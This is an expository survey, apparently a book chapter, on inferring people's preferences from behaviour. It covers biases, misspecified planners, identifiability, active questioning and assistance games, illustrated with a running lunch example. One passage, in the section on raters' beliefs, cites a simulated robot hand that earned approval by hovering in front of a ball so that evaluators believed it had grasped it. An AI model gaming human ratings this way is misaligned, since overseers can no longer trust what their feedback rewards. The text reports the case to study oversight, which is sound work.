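Suppose the bakery's bread gives Mira a pleasure of 4 at lunchtime and a cost later, in the form of a sluggish afternoon and a broken diet. At the fork, she gives later costs only half their weight, which economists call present bias. The salad bar is worth 0 and β is 1. Her ten lunches imply a gap of 1.39, so if c is the later cost,

4 − ½ × c = 1.39

and c is 5.23. With the cost at full weight, the bakery is worth 4 − 5.23 = −1.23, so on reflection the salad is better. An observer who ignores the bias solves 4 − c = 1.39 instead, gets a cost of 2.61, and concludes that the bakery is better by 1.39. The two observers predict exactly the same lunches, but one should order her salads and the other pastries.

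| Weight the observer thinks she gives to later costs | Later cost this implies | Value of the bakery on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 2.61 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 3.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.65 | 4.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 5.23 | −1.23 |

An observer who knows about the bias doesn't need its exact size, since any weight below about 0.65 gives the right sign. Treating the reflective judgement as the one that counts is still a normative assumption. But the bias affects what Mira will do in other situations. If she orders the evening before, the pleasure and the cost are both in the future, so both get half weight. She chooses the bakery only 35 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased Mira would still choose it 80 per cent of the time.

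Present bias also makes people look as if they don't care about things they put off. Say Mira has ten days to claim a refund that is worth 5 to her, and the effort of filling in the form counts as −1. Each day's delay makes the refund very slightly smaller, so without the bias she would claim on the first day. But her bias halves the weight she gives to anything after today. Claiming today is worth −1 + ½ × 5 = 1.5, while claiming tomorrow seems to be worth ½ × (5 − 1) = 2, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison every day until the tenth, when the alternative is no refund at all, and then she fills in the form. On each of the first nine days, an observer who assumes that she has no bias will become surer that the refund is worth less than 1 to her.

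If Mira foresees her own weakness, she may take a longer road to avoid the smell of bread. The observer might then conclude that she enjoys long walks.

Psychologists often describe such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + k × t. With k = 1, a person prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, because the 15 counts as only 7.5. Ten days in advance, the same two rewards count as 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 and 15 ÷ 12 = 1.25, so she plans to wait for the larger one. A constant discount factor never produces this change of mind. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave the observer a model of people who discount in roughly this way and who may also have false beliefs. Such an observer can consider that someone may care about a task and still keep postponing it.

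Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that the model is wrong, especially when people work towards distant goals. If Mira eats plain salads for 29 days so that she can feast on the thirtieth, a model in which she loves plain salad predicts her meals correctly on 29 days out of 30. A model that includes her real goal but slightly misjudges how often she gives in to temptation could easily be less accurate.

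### Options the person never had

An observer also has to assume which options were open. Suppose the salad bar was shut on seven of the ten days, and the assistant doesn't know. On the three days when Mira had a choice, she went to the salad bar twice and the bakery once. The gap is then ln(1 ÷ 2) = −0.69, so the same ten lunches suggest that she prefers salad.

Overlooking an option can be less harmful than inventing one. Suppose there was also a soup stall that Mira never chose. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational and leaves the stall out still infers the right difference in value between pastry and salad, because in that model the odds between two options don't depend on a third. This no longer holds when choices have later consequences. Mira may walk down a street to reach a café that isn't on the assistant's map, find it full and turn back, and the assistant will have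 to explain the walk some other way. Google's route model similarly gave a large reward to a road that the map wrongly marked as private.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). According to Skalse and Abate, the paper showed that the effects can be catastrophic.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard planners tolerate when data are unlimited. The person has a true reward function R and a planner p, and the observer assumes a different planner p′. The observer looks for a reward function R′ that explains the behaviour:

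p′(R′) = π = p(R)

The error in the assumed planner is tolerable if R′ is always as good as R for the purpose at hand. Ranking all policies correctly is a strict purpose, and identifying the best policies is a looser one.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the ranking right | Errors that leave the best policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
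| Corrected maximum entropy | A wrong weight on entropy | Some, but with no simple description |
| Perfect maximiser | None | None |

A wrong β is harmless if the true β is positive, which excludes the perverse Mira, and the same in every state. The error then only changes the scale of the rewards. If Mira's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer doubles every gap and keeps the order. But suppose she chooses carefully at lunch (β = 2) and carelessly at supper (β = ½), and picks her favourite four times out of five at both. Her true gaps are 0.69 at lunch and 2.77 at supper. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers 1.39 for both, and so can't tell that she would rather give up her favourite lunch than her favourite supper.

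The looser purpose allows many more errors. Imagine that Mira likes pastry best, then salad, then soup, but a loud advertisement makes her choose soup more often than salad. As long as she still chooses pastry most often, a Boltzmann-rational observer will order pastry for her. It will make a mistake only when the bakery is shut, because it will then order soup instead of salad. Even the looser guarantee fails with present bias at the fork, because the option Mira chooses most often isn't the one she would think best on reflection.

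The perfect-maximiser model fails the strict test even when it is correct, because perfect behaviour doesn't show how the agent ranks the lesser options. All three models fail even the looser test if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, except that a wrong discount factor does no harm where actions don't affect what happens next.

An error of one percentage point is enough, as in the earlier example of fresh bread. Suppose Mira expects fresh bread on 50 per cent of days, but the observer thinks she expects it on 51. The observer can then explain a visit that is worth 2 to her with rewards of 100 for fresh bread and −100 for stale bread. At 50 per cent, the same rewards make the visit worth 0.

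Inferred rewards aren't guaranteed to be similar to the true ones, even when the assumed discount factor or probabilities are nearly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed this, although Skalse and Abate had supposed otherwise in 2022. The paper measured the error with the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. However small the mistake in either quantity, a distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed. This matters in practice because engineers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and studies of how much people discount the future disagree widely.

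A third result in the paper is that a tiny error in the behaviour itself, meaning the choice probabilities, can reverse the inferred wants. This holds for any planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, including the Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy planners. If Mira only slightly prefers the bakery and goes there 50.1 per cent of the time, an observer who estimates 49.9 per cent gets her preference backwards. The STARC distance counts this as a complete failure because it ignores the scale of the rewards, but Mira would barely notice the wrong lunch. This result therefore seems less alarming than the one about discount factors, where she could lose something she cares about a great deal.

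All these are worst cases, and here too a correct restriction on the candidate reward functions may avoid some of them.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too begin with a worst case, for actions that vary continuously. Suppose Mira can buy any weight of bread and the record shows 312.47 grams. Her choice probabilities could almost match the assumed model, apart from a narrow spike at exactly 312.47 grams under one set of wants. An observer who doesn't know about the spike may then infer very different wants. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because someone has to place the spike after seeing the data.

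Their main theorem excludes such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a curve that bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once a rising reward for pastry has made salad less attractive, a further rise can't make salad more attractive again. The theorem then says that, on average over possible datasets,

(inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

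where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones. It is 0 when they agree.

Suppose the bakery is worth 1.10 more to Mira than the salad bar, and the smell of bread adds 0.29 to its pull. The assumed model would predict that she goes there 75 per cent of the time, but she goes 80 per cent of the time, so D is about 0.007. If the observer knows that the true gap is between −3 and 3, c is about 0.035. The theorem limits the typical error to about 0.63. The actual error is 0.29, and the observer correctly infers that Mira prefers the bakery.

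Present bias creates a much larger mismatch. If Mira's true gap is −1.23, the unbiased model predicts that she goes to the bakery 23 per cent of the time, when she actually goes 80 per cent of the time, and D is about 0.74. The theorem doesn't protect an observer from an error of that size.

Hong and colleagues also show that D grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. But this bound can be very weak. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it only guarantees that D is below 4.4, which is six times the value that was enough to reverse Mira's preference.

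In their experiments, however, small errors in the model of the person always led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person tried to reach a goal of unknown value while avoiding lava, and could also settle for a nearer reward of 1. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip off course, and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad by watching someone who misjudged the engine or was still learning to fly.

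The researchers then recorded ten real players, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. As they gradually changed the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot to this program, the estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear how often the condition on the curves holds. They criticise measuring error by the straight-line distance between rewards, for the same reasons that led them to use STARC. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe a simple navigation problem in which the condition on the curves fails.

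The two sets of results are compatible. In the experiments, the observer knew everything about the reward except one number, such as the position of the landing pad. This ruled out the adjustments that cause trouble in Skalse and Abate's theorems. A designer who can reduce a person's wants to a few well-chosen numbers has reason to expect a better model of the person to give better answers, but nobody has such a list for Mira.

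### Biases that make wants easier to infer

One might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false if the observer knows the bias. They created biased planners by changing one part at a time of the equation that a rational agent uses to value its actions. These are some of them:

| Bias | Change to the equation | Example |
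|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raises each outcome's probability to the power n, then rescales | With n = 2, an 80 per cent chance feels like 94 per cent |
| Optimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × value), then rescales | With ω = 1, an even chance of 2 or 0 feels like an 88 per cent chance of 2 |
| Loss aversion | Shrinks large rewards and multiplies losses by c | With c = 2, losing 3 hurts twice as much as gaining 3 pleases |
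| Short horizon | Plans only h steps ahead | With h = 1, Mira ignores every later cost of bread |

A bias can help an observer infer what someone values. Suppose the later cost of bread is 5, and the observer wants to know whether the pleasure is 2 or 4. If Mira never makes mistakes, she stays away in both cases, since the bakery is worth 2 − 5 = −3 or 4 − 5 = −1, and the observer can't tell which it is. If she instead gives later costs half weight, she values the bakery at 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 or 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so she goes only if the pleasure is 4. An observer who knows her bias can then tell from a single lunch whether the pleasure is 2 or 4.

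Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each, and calculated exactly what an observer should conclude. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person.

Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, and the observer gave the true one a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to him, which raised the probability to about 50 per cent. (I calculated both figures as geometric averages from the reported scores.) They suggest training people to act short-sightedly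 when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

The advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the observer assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guesses. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a larger one was too far away for her to consider. The observer concluded that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more to her.

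An approximate model often did much better. In many cases the observer only had to assume the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It could also confuse two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, and still do better than if it had assumed Boltzmann-rationality. This matches the table of Mira's later costs, where any weight below 0.65 gave the right answer.

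Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. Each simulated person has one bias, whereas a real person has several at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. The experiments therefore show how much a correct model of a person's biases would help, but not how to get one.

### Learning the planner from data

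An alternative is to let a neural network learn the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using a differentiable planner, a network whose planning ordinary training can adjust. Hong and colleagues describe the method as learning biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. No method can learn both the planner and the person's wants from behaviour alone, so this approach still needs assumptions, for instance that the person has the same biases in every task.

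Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner plans less accurately than an exact one, and this loss was much larger than the gain. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases. Better networks than those of 2019 could reduce the loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for assumptions.

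### People who are still learning

Some mistakes go away with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues prove what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner who are still finding out what they like.

The first is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total reward she would have got by always choosing the best option, minus the total she got. An observer can do almost as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is the best one. If lunches are worth between 0 and 1 and her total regret after T lunches is at most √T, an assistant that always orders what she had the day before has a total regret of at most 1 + √T. That averages 0.11 per lunch after 100 lunches, and about 0.01 after 10,000.

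However, the observer may never learn anything else about her wants. Someone who always has pastry for lunch has no regret whether she loves pastry and dislikes everything else or likes all lunches equally. No method can reliably tell these two cases apart.

The second kind of learner is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates of how good each option is, and these estimates approach the truth. An observer who knows β can also recover the strength of her preferences, up to a constant. The observer takes the logarithm of how often she has chosen each option so far, as in the calculation at the fork. If her total error grows no faster than √T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker for options she rarely chooses. If she has soup one day in a hundred, the bound on the error is about a hundred times larger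 than the basic formula gives.

These results are mathematical, without experiments, and they depend on the person improving. If Mira is present-biased and gives in to the smell of bread every day, she never becomes a no-regret learner by her own reflective standard, and an assistant that copied her latest lunch would keep ordering pastries.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

An observer can assume only a limit on how far people go wrong, without modelling how they go wrong. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a declared limit ε for each demonstrator. They then keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most their own ε.

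Mira chooses the bakery on 80% of days and the salad bar on 20%. Suppose the assistant assumes that she loses at most 0.1 per lunch on average. If the bakery is better by g, she loses g on one day in five, so g can be at most 0.5. If the salad bar is better by g, she loses g on four days in five, so g can be at most 0.125. The gap, measured as the bakery's value minus the salad bar's, therefore lies between −0.125 and 0.5, whatever the cause of her mistakes.

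Each additional demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining candidates come close to making the truly best policy optimal under either of two conditions. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal and their declared limits are small. The second is that the demonstrators together cover enough situations to rule out the wrong rewards, even if none of them is nearly optimal.

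They tested the second condition in a grid world with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They scored the inferred rewards by how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under them, so lower was better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The score for a maximum entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' common mistakes as preferences.

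In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made mistakes with the others. A small language model trained on their examples had to rate a correct answer above an answer with at most one error. It did so 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than chance.

The method needs accurate limits, which Kim and colleagues admit may not be available. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance, but a limit that is too tight will exclude the true reward function. A limit loose enough for the present-biased Mira excludes too little. She loses 1.23 on four days in five, an average of 0.98 a day, and a limit of 0.98 allows any gap between −1.23 and 4.91. That range includes the true answer, but it also includes large preferences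 for the bakery.

Adding more people would help only if they wanted what she wants, because the method fits one reward function to everyone. In the grid world, every demonstrator was trying to reach the same square, but the other people who pass the fork at lunchtime may like different food.

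## Collecting evidence that narrows the answer

The assistant can collect other kinds of evidence about Mira instead of watching more people. It can watch her when conditions change, ask her questions, let her teach it, or have her rate what it does. Most of these methods still require an assumption about how she makes decisions.

### Changing the situation

Two women with very different wants behaved identically at the bakery with a queue. Suppose the baker now turns away half the people who try to join, at random. Mira knows this, and she gets her reward for joining, good or bad, even if she is turned away.

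| Mira | Joins | Buys | Gives up | Share who join before | Share who join after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes queueing, loves pastries | −0.8 | 3 | 0 | 73% | 59% |
| Enjoys queueing, hates leaving without a pastry | 1.9 | 0 | −3 | 73% | 79% |

The first woman now puts up with joining for only half a chance of a pastry, while the second enjoys joining either way. Let Φ be the potential that an observer might wrongly add to the queue. Before the change, joining beat walking on by 1 whatever Φ was, but now it does so by 0.38 + 0.31 × Φ, so the observer can work out Φ from how often a woman joins. Behaviour in a new environment is informative because it can depend on differences like Φ, which is also why it is risky to take a reward function there.

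Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result of this kind for people who follow the corrected maximum entropy model with a known weight λ on entropy. Their starting point is that the choice probabilities and the values of the states together determine every reward:

r(s, a) = λ × ln P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × [average of V(s′), weighted by p(s′ | s, a)]

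If someone has the same rewards in two environments, this formula must give the same answer in both. That provides one equation for every state and action, and the only unknowns are the state values in each environment. When the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant.

Counting the independent equations shows whether two environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there must be 2 × |S| − 1 of them, where |S| is the number of states. The bakery before and after the change gives three independent equations for four unknown values, which is enough. Observing two people with the same wants but different known discount factors would also be enough at the original bakery.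 Restricting the reward to a few known features makes the test easier to pass.

No number of environments is enough to determine someone's rewards if part of the state changes independently of what anyone does, as the weather does. Mira may love rain or hate it, but if that adds the same amount to every option on a rainy day, it never affects her choice of lunch. An assistant that only orders her lunch doesn't need to know how she feels about rain, but one that could book her a holiday would. Rolland and colleagues also show that two environments can sometimes provide enough information to act optimally in a third, even when they don't determine the rewards.

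In practice, the environments must differ substantially. If the baker turned away only one person in a hundred, the two women's rates of joining would differ by about 0.3 percentage points, which would take many thousands of visits to detect. Mira must also know what has changed. If she doesn't know that the baker turns people away, she will keep joining 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Mira knows will conclude that Φ is 2, and that she enjoys queueing and only mildly likes pastries.

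### Learning from a series of tasks

An assistant can learn what a person wants much faster if it can choose the situations it observes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a person who has the same private reward across many tasks, each with its own known reward. The private reward depends only on the state, and the person always acts optimally for the sum of the two rewards.

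Suppose the difference between what a pastry and a salad are worth to Mira is between −1 and 1. The assistant first offers her both on equal terms. If she takes the pastry, the assistant offers both again with a charge of 0.5 on the pastry. Each choice halves the range, so after ten choices it is about 0.002 wide. Amin and colleagues' method runs this search for every state at once, so the number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of states.

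This search depends heavily on Mira never making a mistake. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and the pastry is worth 0.4 more to her, there is a 40 per cent chance that she takes the salad on the first trial. If she does, the search continues in the wrong half of the range and never returns to the correct half. The assistant could repeat each offer and count how often she chooses each option, but that takes many more lunches.

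Usually the assistant can't choose what comes next. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider an assistant that acts first, and a person who demonstrates the right behaviour only when the assistant falls short by more than some tolerance ε. The assistant keeps a region of possible weights on the features of an outcome and acts on the weights at its centre. Each correction rules out the half of the region on one side of the centre, and the assistant draws a new, smaller region around the rest. With d features, suitably scaled, the total number of corrections is at most

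2 × d × (d + 1) × ln(4√d ÷ ε)

For three features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 101 corrections, however many lunches the assistant orders. Even then, the assistant may not know what Mira wants. If every day is the same, one correction could teach it what to order without showing why she prefers it.

The guarantee also depends on her noticing when a lunch is bad. Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy's shortfall shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it's there. This is hard to accept if the lunch contains something harmful that she can't taste.

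### Fixing a reward in advance

The formula from Cao and colleagues also shows why economists don't need a second environment if they fix one action's reward in every state. Each fixed reward gives one equation, and one equation per state is exactly enough to solve for the states' values, which then determine all the other rewards.

If a researcher fixes one reward at the wrong value, the estimates of other rewards can be wrong too. Suppose Mira finds giving up slightly embarrassing, so its reward is −0.5, but a researcher sets the rewards for giving up and walking on to 0. The researcher will then estimate the reward for buying 0.5 too high and the reward for joining 0.45 too low. These estimates will still predict her behaviour at the original bakery perfectly. Once the baker starts turning people away, though, the researcher will expect her to join 59 per cent of the time, when she actually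 joins 63 per cent of the time. Watching her after the change would expose the error.

If walking on and giving up are both really worth 0.5, setting them to 0 lowers every reward by 0.5. This doesn't change any predictions as long as the task never ends. The reference action therefore needs to be equally good in every state, but it doesn't need to be worth 0. Doing nothing may be a poor reference action, since it can feel very different in a queue than on the street.

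### Asking the right question

A question can offer Mira a choice she would never otherwise face. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that she goes to the bakery for the bread or for a chat with the baker. Asking whether she prefers the bakery or the salad bar wouldn't help, because she would give the same answer either way. The assistant could instead ask whether she would rather have a pastry delivered or buy a salad at the bakery. If she would choose the pastry 80 per cent of the time if she goes for the bread, and 20 per cent of the time if she goes for the chat, one answer makes the assistant 80 per cent sure which explanation is right.

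Active preference learning automates this by choosing the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. But a system that starts out wrongly confident will waste its first questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that have already learned from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby. The robot may then conclude that she doesn't mind being close to hot coffee.

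The method starts with a diagnosis of which features the demonstrations covered well, which they neglected, and which don't matter for the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks mainly about the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about before showing two possible movements and asking which is better.

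Merker and colleagues first tested this with simulated people and a simulated robot arm, in 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. They scored each method by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. The adjusted starting point beat standard active learning by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one scene with two neglected features.

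They then recruited 12 people, who each tried the standard and adjusted starting points, both with and without explanations. Each of the four combinations involved two tasks of ten questions. Both changes clearly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, but did not make participants feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. Participants' rankings of the four combinations showed no clear preference.

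The study has an important limit as evidence about values, because participants were conveying an assigned goal rather than discovering or reporting their own. The researchers told them what the robot should do, such as keeping the mug upright, and showed them three good examples. This gave the researchers a correct answer for comparison. The robot also received the correct diagnosis of which features the demonstrations had neglected. In the simulations, where it used a predicted diagnosis, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature.

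Focusing on one feature can also hide how much it matters relative to the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained no information about trade-offs. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. An assistant that asks Mira to consider only the healthiness of her lunch will learn which lunch she thinks is healthier, but not how much pleasure she would give up for better health.

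### Letting the person teach

In an assistance game, the person can act to teach the robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game and showed with a small example that doing a task as well as possible can be a poor way to teach it.

A woman wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and only she knows θ. She first makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples:

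| What she makes | Her own items are worth | What the robot then makes | The robot's items are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, but someone who takes it into account does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. She should make one of each even if the robot expects her to ignore it.

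Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. A person acting only for reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A person who was teaching visited other good areas too. Across 500 reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations than after the reward-only ones.

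The gain is larger when the robot knows that the person is teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated a kitchen in which a robot has to help cook one of several recipes without being told which. In one case the robot thinks the cook wants salad, but she waits instead of adding spinach. A cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so the robot concludes that she wants soup. With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often:

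| How reliably the cook chooses | Robot assumes ordinary behaviour | Cook teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps when the cook chooses almost at random. The simulated cook and robot also follow matching strategies, which real people and machines would need a way to reach. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who wants a red or a blue object and has a red and a blue button. Pressing the button of the same colour or the opposite colour works equally well, as long as the robot expects the convention the person is using.

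Finding such strategies also takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem exponentially easier by using the fact that the human already knows the reward, without requiring the human to be perfectly rational. Teaching still emerged in the larger problems they solved.

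An assistant often won't know whether Mira is teaching. Suppose she picks her favourite lunch 80 per cent of the time on ordinary days and 99 per cent of the time when she is teaching. On the first day she has salad. An assistant with no earlier opinion will be 99 per cent sure that she prefers salad if it thinks she is teaching, but only 80 per cent sure if it doesn't. Mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour only makes it learn more slowly, whereas if she chose salad on an ordinary day despite preferring something else, mistaking that for teaching makes it confident of the wrong answer.

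In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that the literal interpretation is more robust to this kind of error in any game where the human and robot share a payoff. Their experiments with human data support the result. So unless Mira has said she is giving a demonstration, the assistant should probably assume that her lunch isn't meant to teach it anything. As Amin and colleagues point out, cooperation in a single environment also leaves some rewards unidentifiable, so even a willing teacher may need to demonstrate in more than one situation.

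### What the rater thought had happened

Mira could also rate the lunches the assistant orders. Suppose she gives a high rating to a salad that she thinks was made that morning, although it is a day old. An assistant that attaches the rating to what it delivered will learn that she likes old salad. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes attaching the rating to what the rater believed had happened. The paper mentions a simulated robot hand that earned approval by hovering in front of a ball, because evaluators watching a video thought it had grasped the ball. If the system had modelled that belief, it could have learned that they liked grasping.

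In their model, a person cares about certain features of an outcome, each with its own weight. Her rating and the true value use the same weights but different feature strengths:

rating = Σ (believed strength of each feature) × (its weight)

true value = Σ (actual strength of each feature) × (its weight)

An observer who knows the believed strengths can work back from ratings to weights. Lang and Forré's example is a child called Alice, who rates four stories:

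- A story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson gets −3.
- One with non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson gets 1.
- One with something scary and a moral lesson gets 0.
- One with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons gets 4.

The second and fourth ratings imply a weight of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict how much she would like any other story described by these features.

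The method fails when a feature never enters the rater's beliefs. In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of computer code. One contains a security flaw that she doesn't notice, so none of her ratings depend on how much she dislikes such flaws. A system could conclude that she likes them without contradicting any rating. Lang and Forré describe everything that remains open with one formula:

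ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ 𝒱)

Here 𝒱 contains the possible weights, and ker E contains the changes in weights that don't change any rating. Λ converts those changes into their effects on the true values of outcomes. If all these effects are zero, the ratings determine the true values.

A fifth piece of code solves the problem in the example. It has the same features as the misjudged one, but this time the evaluator notices the flaw. The difference between the two ratings is therefore the weight she gives to flaws, so the system can correct her earlier rating without asking her again. She doesn't have to understand everything she rates, as long as she understands each important feature in at least one piece of code and the system knows where she was mistaken.

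An observer is unlikely to know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows, and if its own ambiguity is zero. A more general model is more likely to meet the first condition but can leave more ambiguity, which prior knowledge helps to reduce. In a small grid where a hand has to press a button, for example, the ambiguity disappears if the observer knows that the rater doesn't care which way round the scene is.

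These results are mathematical and assume that the rater can give each outcome an exact score that matches her values. They also cover only the rater's errors about what happened. If Mira knows exactly what she ate but gives a high rating out of politeness, this model will incorrectly treat the rating as a sign of enjoyment.

### Inferring wants from other wants

Some wants never show up in behaviour because the occasion never arises. Few people have had to remove a scorpion from their bedroom, but nearly everyone would want to if they found one. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that an AI system can infer such wants from other wants it already knows about, because people want many things as a means to something else. If the system knows that someone wants to stay healthy and believes scorpions are dangerous, it can infer that they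 would want the scorpion gone without ever having seen them encounter one.

The main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. She may not value being vaccinated for its own sake, only for its effect on her chance of flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is its value in itself and the sum covers the further outcomes x that it affects. The impact on each x is the difference that o makes to its expected value:

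Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)]

Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks vaccination lowers her chance of flu from 10 to 4 per cent, so its impact is −0.4 − (−1) = 0.6. If the sore arm is worth −0.2, vaccination is worth 0.4, and she should want it. If she learned she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and vaccination would be worth −0.2. De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should describe what vaccination causes. If vaccinated people were healthier only because cautious people get vaccinated, the impact would also be 0.

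An observer can also reason backwards from Miriam's choice to how bad flu is for her. If she chooses the injection, the harm of flu times 0.06 must be at least 0.2, so flu must be at least 3.3 units bad for her. But if she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by only one percentage point, flu must be at least 20 units bad. The observer therefore needs to know her beliefs, as in the example of Mira going to the bakery hoping for fresh bread.

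De Font-Reaulx warns that inverse reinforcement learning might attribute to Miriam a reward simply for being vaccinated and miss the connection with flu. A bare utility function does lose that connection. A Markov decision process that includes flu as a later state can represent it, but potential shaping can move the reward from avoiding flu to getting the injection without changing her behaviour. Seeing what Miriam does after learning she is immune can separate the two explanations. She will skip the injection if she wants to avoid flu, but will still have it if she likes being vaccinated.

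The proposal is most useful for predicting reactions to new events, such as a catastrophe that would threaten nearly everything people care about. It is less useful for finding the basic wants that the others follow from. It also assumes that people pursue their goals sensibly, which Mira may not do when she smells bread. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when a want depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless. No experiments show how well the method works on real people's wants.

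### When the planner is still unknown

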